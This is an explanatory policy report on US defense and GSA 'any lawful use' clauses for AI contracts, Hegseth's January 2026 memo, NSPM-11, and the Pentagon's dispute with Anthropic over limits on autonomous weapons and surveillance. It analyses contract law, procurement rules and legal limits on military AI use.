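# "Any lawful use" terms in US defense contracts with AI companies

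## How the US military buys AI models and where company rules came in

An "any lawful use" clause is a contract term that lets the US government use a company's AI system for anything the law permits, even if the company's own rules for customers forbid it. In January 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered its officials to put this language into contracts for AI services. These services mostly use large language models, the software behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. All four companies already had contracts with the military. Anthropic refused the new term, and the department then declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The other three later made agreements for classified work. Much of the contract text is secret. The companies have published some of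 it, and some came out through a lawsuit over public records, but much of the rest is known only from company statements and unnamed officials.

### Where a company can set limits

A company that objects to some use of its model can try to prevent that use through its usage policy, its contract with the customer, or technical limits in the model and the filters around it.

A usage policy lists what customers may and may not do with a company's product, and the company alone writes it and can change it. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" use until 2024, and Google dropped a similar pledge in 2025, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. A usage policy legally binds a government customer only to the extent that the contract makes it binding. When OpenAI (2025) announced its first agreement with the Defense Department, it said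 publicly that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies, but it did not publish the contract clause behind that statement.

A limit in the contract is harder to change, because both sides have to agree. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court opinion in the later lawsuit. But a contract term does not block a prohibited use as it happens. Someone has to learn of the breach and then act on it.

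Technical limits work at the moment of use. Developers train models to decline some requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that detect prohibited requests or answers and can block them. In an example from The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. The article is about a disputed contract document that called for "minimal refusal rates". These safeguards do not check whether a request is legal, so they can block a lawful request and let an unlawful one through. The same question about a list of phone numbers, for example, may come from an officer with a warrant or one without. Companies can also switch the safeguards off for a favored customer. By early 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's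 unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*.

### Standard contracts, other transactions and integrators

How far a company's rules apply in a government contract depends on how the government buys. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, described the main ways the government buys in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, published in Washington Technology.

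Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a rulebook with default clauses and fixed procedures for disputes. Part 12 of the FAR covers products already on sale in the commercial market. The government buys these on commercial terms, and the regulation restricts its power to demand more than other customers get. The vendor's usage policy is therefore the starting point, and an agency that wants wider rights has to ask for them and often pay extra. The process is largely the same when an agency adds an AI feature to a software license it already holds. Agencies that order under the master contracts of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's civilian purchasing agency, also mostly have to accept the terms in those contracts. Part 15 of the FAR gives an agency much more room to negotiate its own terms on usage, data and oversight, but it is slow,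 and agencies in a hurry for AI tend to avoid it.

An other transaction agreement, or OT, is a defense contract outside the FAR. The department uses OTs for research, prototypes and some production, and it used them for all four of its 2025 agreements with the AI companies. The two sides negotiate the terms, so an agency can secure broad rights and a company can write in restrictions. Tillipman concluded that it is not unusual for a contractor to restrict what the government does with its product, and she has a strong legal case. But a company has less protection under an OT than under Part 12, where a vendor's usual policy applies even if the vendor says nothing. Under an OT, the policy applies only if the agreement includes it, so a vendor facing a demand for "any lawful use" has no regulatory default in its favor.

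The military also gets models through integrators, contractors that build another company's model into systems they sell to the government. The best-known is Palantir, which makes data-analysis software. In November 2024, Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to put Claude into secure government environments, R&D World reported. By July 2025, Anthropic was describing Claude as part of working military systems on classified networks. OpenAI's models took a similar path through Microsoft. The government approved Microsoft's Azure cloud service, with OpenAI models in it, for the highest classification level months before OpenAI had its own Defense Department prototype contract, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

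When the military buys a model through an integrator, the developer has one agreement with the integrator, and the integrator has another with the government. The developer's restrictions bind the integrator, but they constrain the analyst using the model only if the integrator's contract with the government repeats them or the software enforces them.

### The 2025 prototype agreements

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made the four agreements in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's came first and appears in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). On 14 July, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and a firm called AIQ Phase LLC, whose award must by elimination be xAI's.

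The government committed only $1,999,998 of the ceiling to each company at signing. OpenAI's total was still about $2 million at the last update recorded by the contract-tracking site HigherGov, on 31 March 2026. The official notices gave July 2026 as the estimated completion date, but Anthropic called its award a two-year agreement. OpenAI's procurement record shows that its end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027, making the agreement two years long.

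The official and company descriptions of the work's purpose differ in tone. The notices called for the companies to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". CDAO described agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, and its chief, Doug Matty, listed warfighting, intelligence and business systems among the areas where they would be used. OpenAI's announcement emphasized health care for service members, acquisition data and cyber defense, and on its own made the contract sound like an office-software project.

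More detail came out in September 2026. The Intercept, working with a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. The released records state the aim of the prototypes as to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also describe a relationship closer than that of a shop and its customer:

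- The department could give the companies test datasets, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would report on the performance of their models, comment on the department's AI strategy and forecast where the technology was going.
- Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would take part in tabletop exercises, simulations of real situations, with military staff. Google would also brief the department on adversaries' AI tactics and run seminars on "responsible AI".
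- The companies would forecast the risks of their own coming models, so that the department could avoid "strategic surprise".
- The exchange was meant to refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to the risk forecasts in particular. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products, and that independent assessors should do it instead. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, said the mention of autonomous systems was a reason to doubt the companies' professed limits on autonomous weapons. The phrase is weak evidence for that, because it appears in a list beside cybersecurity and could cover anything from a supply drone to a program that repairs servers. The government's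 descriptions of the deliverables it added later might have clarified what the phrase meant, but they are redacted.

An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026 and covering classified networks, goes further by placing OpenAI engineers inside the military and allowing them to deploy to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The Intercept found no such section in the papers for Google or xAI, but OpenAI's was the only classified-network contract in the release, so little can be concluded from the difference. The article quotes no passage from the 2025 agreements that permits or forbids a particular use. The papers show that the companies had staff close to the work and regular channels for raising concerns, but no quoted passage gives them a veto.

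### Unclassified and classified networks

The department grades its computing systems by Impact Level, according to the sensitivity of the information they may hold. Systems at Levels 6 and 7 can store classified information (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A model needs approval for a level before staff can use it there. Google already had systems authorized at Level 6 and at Top Secret when it received its 2025 award, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. Those systems were air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks.

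In early 2026, Axios reported that Claude was the only one of the four companies' models available on the military's classified systems, through Palantir. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ran on unclassified systems, even though Google's infrastructure was approved for classified work. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that classified work would need "a new or modified agreement". The department was therefore negotiating with all the companies over classified use at about the same time, and it could insist on the same clause with each.

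The clause hardly matters on unclassified systems. An unnamed source told Axios that people there would use the model to make their PowerPoint slides a little faster, not to develop autonomous weapons. The military plans operations and handles intelligence on classified systems, so the uses that worry the companies would occur there. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, for tasks including "target identification."

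Secrecy also makes it harder for a company to check that the military follows its limits. One Axios source doubted that Anthropic could see enough of the military's use of Claude to be comfortable with every use, while another said that the company did have visibility and was confident that the military followed its policies. Bloomberg News later asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, and he said he did not know.

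### Timeline, July 2025 to November 2026

- 14 July 2025: CDAO announces the prototype awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- 9 January 2026: The Defense Department releases its AI strategy memo, one of two that Lee, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, describe.
- 6 February 2026: OpenAI and the department sign a document agreeing to an expanded version of OpenAI's contract, according to records released to The Intercept.
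- 24 February 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Amodei until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" term.
- 26 February 2026: Anthropic refuses.
- 27 February 2026: President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announces a deal with the department, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- 28 February 2026: OpenAI defends the deal and publishes contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, adding to them on 2 March.
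- By early March 2026: xAI has a deal to run Grok on classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.
- 3 March 2026: Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a supply-chain risk.
- 4 March 2026: Defense officials notify Anthropic, by Amodei's account in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).
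- 6 March 2026: The department's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic products within 180 days.
- 9 March 2026: Anthropic files a civil complaint and, separately, a petition to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, as Beck reported for Lawfare.
- 26 March 2026: Judge Rita Lin rules for Anthropic in the California case.
- 8 April 2026: The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the designation while it hears the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).
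- 1 May 2026: The department announces classified-work agreements with SpaceX (by then merged with xAI), OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, on top of one with Google, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported.
- 19 May 2026: Government lawyers defend the designation before the D.C. Circuit, at a hearing covered in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).
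- 5 June 2026: President Trump issues NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies.
- Late August 2026: A federal judge overturns the parallel designation at issue in California.
- 25 September 2026: The D.C. Circuit upholds the designation before it, a ruling reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
- 1 October 2026: GSA issues an AI policy for new contracts, the subject of a report by Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.
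- 13 October 2026: Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).
- 23 October 2026: News emerges of Defense Department guidance to its buyers on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI, through Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.
- 20 November 2026: The rehearing request is still undecided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case.

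## The orders that created the requirement

Two orders set the terms on which the US military now buys AI. Defense Secretary Hegseth signed the first, a memo, on 9 January 2026, and President Trump signed the second, NSPM-11, on 5 June. Both are public except for classified annexes, while most of the contracts that followed are not. Hegseth's memo covers what the military may do with a model it has bought. NSPM-11 deals mostly with whether a company has any practical way to block those uses.

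### Hegseth's memo of 9 January

Most of *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memo from the Department of War (2026), is about speed. In it, Hegseth launched seven projects. One gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models at every classification level. Another develops AI agents for managing battles, including "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Company rules appear in only one paragraph, on the fifth page, under a heading that includes the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

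The paragraph contains two commands about those rules. First, the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Second, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, the department's senior buying official, must put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July 2026).

The first command is about which products the department picks. Hegseth gave it no deadline, put no official in charge of it and set no test for when a model counts as "free". On a narrow reading, it requires only that the vendor's written usage policy not bind the military. On a wider reading, it also covers the trained refusals and filters that companies use to enforce their policies, which constrain an officer using the model at least as much as the written policy does. The phrase "may limit" favors the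 wider reading, since a rule that has never blocked anything could still count.

The second command covers contract wording, and permission in a contract does not make a model answer. Suppose an analyst asks for help with a lawful strike plan and the model declines. A bare "any lawful use" term entitles the analyst to ask, but whether the vendor has broken the contract depends on what else the contract requires of the software. Hegseth left that open because he supplied only the words "any lawful use", not a full clause.

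Some press reports wrongly say that CDAO was told to write the clause. The memo assigned that job to the Under Secretary. In the same paragraph, it told CDAO to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and to bring the department's existing AI guidance into line with the memo. CDAO can settle the terms of its own agreements, while the Under Secretary's acquisition office sets contracting policy for the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the defense agencies.

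Hegseth repeated the point in a speech on 12 January. "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars," he said, adding that the department would use AI within the laws that govern it. Lee and colleagues, who are government-contracts lawyers, read the memo as ruling out any usage constraint beyond those in statute. Statute is narrower than Hegseth's own word, "lawful", which would ordinarily also cover the Constitution, treaties and binding regulations.

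In the same memo, Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. A safeguard that exists only as department policy is therefore easier to remove than one that Congress enacted. He also listed testing, certification, security approvals and contracting among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers".

*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a procurement-law commentary, objects to this combination, arguing that "any lawful use" language shifts responsibility for managing risk from the vendor to the government, while the memo lets officials negotiate away the government's own oversight. The memo does not abolish testing or certification, and the board might waive very little in practice. But defense officials could not waive a company's usage policy, and Hegseth set out to remove that check in the same document that made the internal checks easier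 to waive.

### The missing standard clause

On 3 February 2026, Lee and colleagues described the new contract language as "not yet publicly released". The July deadline has since passed, and no standard text appears to be public. The department may have sent one to its contracting officers without publishing it, or it may have settled the wording separately with each company, but there is no good public evidence for either.

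The department has published template wording on a related subject. On 20 October, John Tenaglia, its principal director for pricing, contracting and acquisition policy, sent buyers a memo on the administration's "unbiased AI principles", which require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Harper reported that it came with three templates: a form for the requesting office to choose what the vendor must disclose, standard language for inviting bids, and standard contract language. Compliance with the White House directives behind the memo is mandatory, but each part of the department may adapt the wording to the risks of each purchase. Harper's account does not mention an "any lawful use" clause. Tenaglia works under the same Under Secretary whom Hegseth told to write one, so that organization can evidently produce and publish model AI language. This is weak evidence that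 no clause exists, but it makes oversight a less likely explanation for the department's silence about one.

A standard clause would normally go into the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's additions to the FAR. The department began rewriting the DFARS in December 2025. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* describes a two-phase process in which the department first issues class deviations, which change the rules for all its buyers at once, and then opens the permanent text to public comment. The first set of deviations took effect on 1 February 2026, so the acquisition office had a quick way to issue an "any lawful use" clause well before July.

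Even a published DFARS clause might not cover the four 2025 prototype agreements, which matter most here. The DFARS governs procurement contracts, and these agreements are OTs, which federal law defines as something other than contracts. Read strictly, Hegseth's phrase "any DoW contract" may not cover them either.

Hegseth did not distinguish new contracts from existing ones. The 180 days in his sentence is much more naturally read as a deadline, because he used the same wording for CDAO's 90-day deadline a line earlier, but the sentence could also mean that the order covers only services "procured within 180 days" and so expires in July. Under either reading, the memo binds the department's officials and not its suppliers, so an official who wants the new term in a signed agreement generally has to get the company to accept an amendment. If the company refuses, the official can stop ordering,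 let the agreement expire or terminate it. The department also wanted the term from companies it had already signed, as shown by Hegseth's February ultimatum to Anthropic, whose prototype agreement was then seven months old.

### NSPM-11 and control of systems in use

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump complained of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and wanted a supply chain that nobody could cut in a conflict. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "any lawful use" or mention usage policies. It covers the "national security enterprise", meaning the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that develops or uses national security systems. It replaced National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 order on the same subject.

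| | Hegseth's memo | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Defense Department | Defense Department, intelligence agencies and others with national security systems |
| Main demand on vendors' terms | Permission for any lawful use | No company able to block, disable or degrade a system, or materially modify it without approval |
| Subcontractors | Not mentioned | Included in the order to end contracts |
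| Consequence for a company | None stated | Loss of contracts, with waivers of up to one year |
| Deadline for the main demand | 8 July 2026 | None |

Section 2(c) contains the main demand. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. They must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade the system, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

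The test is what a company could do, even if it never does it. Any company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access, so an ordinary cloud service fails the test as written. A contract can forbid the company to cut off access but does not remove its ability to do so. To remove that ability, the government would have to hold a copy of the model on machines the company cannot reach, or keep a rival model ready so that no single shutdown matters. Section 2(c) would also apply to cloud hosts and integrators, which are commercial entities too and can often switch a system off as easily as the developer can.

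It is unclear how much the words about approval cover. They follow "materially modify", and the most literal reading attaches them to that verb alone. A company could then never hold the power to block or disable a system, even if an agency had agreed to it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, a fact sheet issued with the order, supports a softer reading, in which no entity can "disable, degrade, or modify" a system "without prior approval". On this reading, an agency could approve a contract in which the vendor runs a safety filter, and the filter would be consistent with the order. On the literal reading, the same filter would conflict with the order once a mission depended on the system. The fact sheet is not part of the order, but it is the best evidence of what the White House meant.

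Neither text makes clear whether a model's refusal counts as preventing "use of" the whole system. Declining one request does not obviously do so, but a filter that blocks every targeting question comes close, at least for an officer whose job is targeting. NSPM-11 may conflict with OpenAI's safety stack on this point.

If a company discovers a way to trick its model and tightens a filter in response, the model may refuse more often. If that counts as a "material" modification, a term the order does not define, the company needs government approval before it makes the fix. Hegseth wants each new model in use within 30 days of release, and a new model is clearly a material modification. The two rules are compatible only if agencies approve updates quickly.

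NSPM-11 adds to Hegseth's January memo by addressing the vendor's control over the model as well as the military's permission to use it. If a contract allows any lawful use but the model runs on the vendor's servers behind the vendor's filters, the vendor can still block a request, which section 2(c) is meant to prevent. A contract that bans mass domestic surveillance seems to satisfy section 2(c) if the model is installed on a government network that the vendor cannot reach, because the vendor has no technical means of enforcing the ban. That contract still conflicts with the memo, which calls for removing the written limit as well. Under a contract that satisfies both orders, the vendor has neither a written limit on lawful uses nor the ability to block them.

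Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, made a similar distinction in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen wrote that the dispute between the department and Anthropic was over who controls a deployed system and what that system may lawfully do. NSPM-11 gives the government control and denies vendors "kill switches," but it does not settle whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful.

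### The surveillance provision

Section 2(d) comes closest to setting a firm limit on AI use. It bars national security agencies from developing or using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" or for censorship, and from building ideological bias into it. Their use of AI must also be consistent with the Constitution and the laws and regulations that protect Americans' privacy. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for compliance.

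Section 2(d)'s ban on surveillance does not apply to a program that is legal and authorized by the right official, however many people it monitors. The word "unauthorized" extends the ban slightly, to cover an officer who runs an otherwise legal search without the necessary sign-off. A vendor's ban on mass surveillance of Americans can go much further, because it can prohibit programs that are both legal and authorized.

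Section 7 of the order has the usual disclaimer that the order creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the government. A citizen or vendor therefore could not sue over a breach of section 2(d) itself, though either might have a claim under some other law. A president can also change the order at any time.

The privacy group EPIC dismissed the civil-liberties language as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense and the second author of the Council on Foreign Relations pair, found more continuity with Biden's memorandum than change. He thought that a human chain of command with accountable commanders was the right approach, but doubted whether people would trust this White House to apply it. The two criticisms are fairly compatible, because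 the section mostly restates duties that officials already had, and its value therefore depends on those officials.

Nguyen wanted Congress to write the surveillance ban into the coming defense and intelligence bills, and Horowitz wanted it to monitor closely how the agencies use AI. That monitoring may have become harder. On 20 November 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House and their contracting agency "immediately" about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), on a page that also carries its later notices. An AI company that wanted to show Congress its correspondence with the Defense Department would have to take that order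 into account.

### Ending contracts over a "pattern of conduct"

Hegseth's memo set no penalty for a company that kept its restrictions, but section 3(b) of NSPM-11 requires agency heads to end contracts, "to the maximum extent permissible by law", with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2. The Secretary decides for military systems, the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems, and other agency heads for their own systems.

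The order allows termination "for default or for convenience". In a termination for default, the government holds that the contractor failed to do what it promised. The government can charge the contractor the extra cost of a replacement, and the default hurts the company when it bids on later contracts. In a termination for convenience, the government no longer wants the contract and normally pays for the work already done. A company that refuses to sign a new term has not broken a promise, so termination for convenience seems appropriate for a disagreement over policy. Termination for default would fit a company that agreed to keep a system running and then switched it off.

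The provision applies to companies rather than single contracts, so a vendor could lose work at several agencies because of its conduct under one agreement. Section 3(b) expressly includes work as a subcontractor, which means a developer could not avoid it by supplying its model through an integrator, as happened when Claude first reached classified networks. An agency that applied section 3(b) to a developer would also have to deal with the integrator's use of that developer's model.

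Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year where they need the company, for example to continue operations already under way, run tests or share intelligence about threats. The agency head must personally report each waiver in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The order does not make clear whether an agency may renew a waiver.

It also does not define a "pattern of conduct" or provide for notice to the company or a hearing. Crowell & Moring read the provision as an order to end contracts with AI companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products". The text is somewhat narrower, because the conduct has to be repeated and has to conflict with section 2, where the relevant policy is about the power to block or alter a system. A vendor that asked for a written ban on some use, but gave up every technical means of enforcing it, would have a fair argument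 that its conduct did not conflict with that policy. Agencies may still act in line with the firm's broader reading, because Trump issued the order three months after the department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The words "to the maximum extent permissible by law" also mean that section 3(b) gives officials no new legal power. They can end only contracts they could already have ended under the contracts' own terms and existing law. But Trump took away much of their discretion to leave such contracts in place.

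### The deadlines in NSPM-11

Trump set two rounds of deadlines. The first was 3 September 2026, 90 days after he signed. By then, the Defense Secretary had to revise DoD Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, and other officials had to produce a governance policy for AI in national security systems, a plan for access to computing power and a classified annex.

The second round was due on 3 October, 120 days after the order. It included common methods for testing AI systems, a joint strategy for managing AI risk and a review of how the military and the intelligence agencies buy AI. The review was meant to help them bring in the newest models from several vendors quickly, and it would be the natural place to turn section 2(c) into standard contract language. Crowell & Moring expected the order's policies to become contract requirements and advised AI vendors to watch for them.

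It is unclear how much of this the agencies delivered, or whether they delivered it on time. Outsiders could not confirm all of it, because the annex is classified and the testing methods go to the White House for review before publication "where appropriate". Tenaglia's October templates are not evidence that the agencies met these requirements, because they carry out an earlier executive order and a budget office memo on ideological bias.

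Sections 2(c) and 3(b), the two provisions that matter most to a vendor, have no deadline. They applied as policy from the day Trump signed, and an agency could act on them without waiting for the other documents.

### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration published a draft "any lawful" clause on 6 March 2026, a week after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The draft was for GSA's own contracts, but military buyers can also order through them. Since the Defense Department's standard language is not public, the draft is a useful example of how a government lawyer might write such a term.

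GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Hegseth had not expressly addressed refusals, but under GSA's terms the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company behind the model. Vendors would not have to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves.

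In practice, this would have treated a vendor's safeguards differently depending on whether they were in the model's weights. The vendor would have had to remove a filter, or an instruction that it gives the model before each conversation, because it can do so without changing the weights. It could have left in place refusals that come from training, which are in the weights, even though they may reflect the same policy. The draft did not define "discretionary", so a vendor might also have argued that a refusal was not discretionary because it came from a legal duty or from the model's unreliability at the task.

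The draft clause would have overridden any conflicting vendor policy. It would also have made the contractor responsible for the model's developer, even if the developer was not a party to the contract. But an agency and a contractor could have agreed to revise the license and the refusal rule for a particular order, so an agency could have let a vendor keep its limits.

Industry objected, and GSA dropped both the broader license and the ban on refusals in its 17 June draft. The revised license covered only the purposes and scope of work set out in the contract or order, and only the features the vendor sells commercially, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), counted the narrower license among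 the draft's main protections for contractors. GSA, the main civilian buyer, was thus seeking less control over vendors two weeks after NSPM-11 directed national security agencies to take more.

Safety filters could still have caused trouble under the June draft because it required contractors to "ensure" that a model met the unbiased AI principles. The March text had required only commercial efforts. Pullin and colleagues warned that a vendor's built-in content moderation might put a contractor in breach, and advised contractors to record the government questions that their models declined to answer.

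GSA also softened that duty in the final version, to "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual and objective. Will reported no return of the "any lawful" license or the ban on refusals. The vendor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails, and the government may suspend its use of the model at any time.

The final clause prevails over a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. How much this limits a vendor depends on the license. If GSA kept the June wording, a usage policy could not prohibit a purpose that the parties had written into the order, but it might still restrict other uses.

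GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, effective 19 October 2026, and planned to add it to its main schedule contracts on 6 November. Contracting officers may also change existing contracts at their discretion. The clause stays in place until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking with public comment. As of early October, GSA had announced no dates for that rulemaking.

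## What "lawful" allows

What an "any lawful use" clause permits depends on what counts as law. Many of the best-known restraints on military AI are presidential orders or department policies, which the executive branch can change without asking Congress or the vendor. The distinction matters most for the two uses that Anthropic refused to support, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. No US statute bans fully autonomous weapons. Several laws restrict surveillance, but Congress wrote most of them with wiretaps in mind, and they leave room for an agency to buy data about Americans and use AI to analyze it.

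### Law, policy and who decides

| Kind of rule | Who can change it | What a breach means |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Congress and the states, by amendment; courts interpret it | The use is unlawful |
| Statute | Congress | The use is unlawful |
| Treaty | The president and Senate make it; Congress can override it in domestic law | The use breaks international law, though US courts enforce only some treaties |
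| Executive order | The president, at any time | Officials have disobeyed the president; outsiders can rarely sue |
| Department directive | The defense secretary or deputy secretary | Officials have broken an internal rule and may face discipline |

It is unclear whether breaking an executive order or a directive makes a use "unlawful" under a contract. A vendor could argue that an officer who disobeys a binding order is not acting lawfully. The department could answer that a rule it can waive on its own authority is not law. Courts sometimes hold agencies to their own rules, mostly when the rules protect individuals. But in *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use recordings that tax agents had made of a suspect without the approval their agency's manual required. The Court reasoned that neither the Constitution nor a statute required the approval.

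Even if "lawful" requires compliance with department policies, a bare "any lawful use" term depends on the rules in force on the day of the use. When the department loosens a directive, the contract permits more without an amendment. A contract can avoid this by naming a fixed version, as OpenAI's does with the department's policy on autonomous weapons.

The government decides at the time whether a use is lawful. A commander makes that decision for a strike, usually with advice from a military lawyer. An intelligence agency's general counsel makes it for a surveillance program, but the Justice Department can overrule the general counsel. In February 2025, Trump ordered the whole executive branch to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. A defense official told the news site NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that responsibility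 for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

Judges usually rule on whether a use is lawful much later, if at all. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves some kinds of surveillance in advance, but for most other uses someone has to sue and show a concrete injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was monitoring them or certainly would. People rarely learn that they are in a classified database, so a court may never review the government's reading of the law.

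### No ban on autonomous weapons

The *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, says that U.S. policy "does not prohibit" lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to "a number of news reports." Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote in a 6 July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using them in war. She cites the same briefing, which is about policy, but her legal claim is also correct.

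Congress has also put few limits on the AI models themselves. As of April it had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). But it has required some assessment. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the yearly National Defense Authorization Act, describes a provision that requires the department to write a framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and apply it to its major systems by January 2028. Congress set no performance threshold. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so a model that serves a small targeting team could escape the mandatory assessment.

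The law of war still applies. Commanders must aim attacks at military targets, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and must take feasible precautions. A weapon that nobody can direct at a military target is illegal whether or not it is autonomous. But these rules don't set a minimum accuracy for weapons. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it considered current models too unreliable, and a weapon can be less reliable than its developer would like and still be legal.

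A treaty ban is not close. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations want one, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States does not, and it can block a ban in the United Nations talks that began in 2014 because they work by consensus. The US government argued in a March 2018 white paper that automated targeting could make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties.

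### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main rules for these weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as DoD Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012. It sorts weapons by what the operator does, and the common phrases about a human and a "loop" correspond roughly to its categories:

- A semi-autonomous weapon ("human in the loop") attacks only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Guided missiles that home in on a chosen target belong here.
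- An autonomous weapon ("human out of the loop") can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it.
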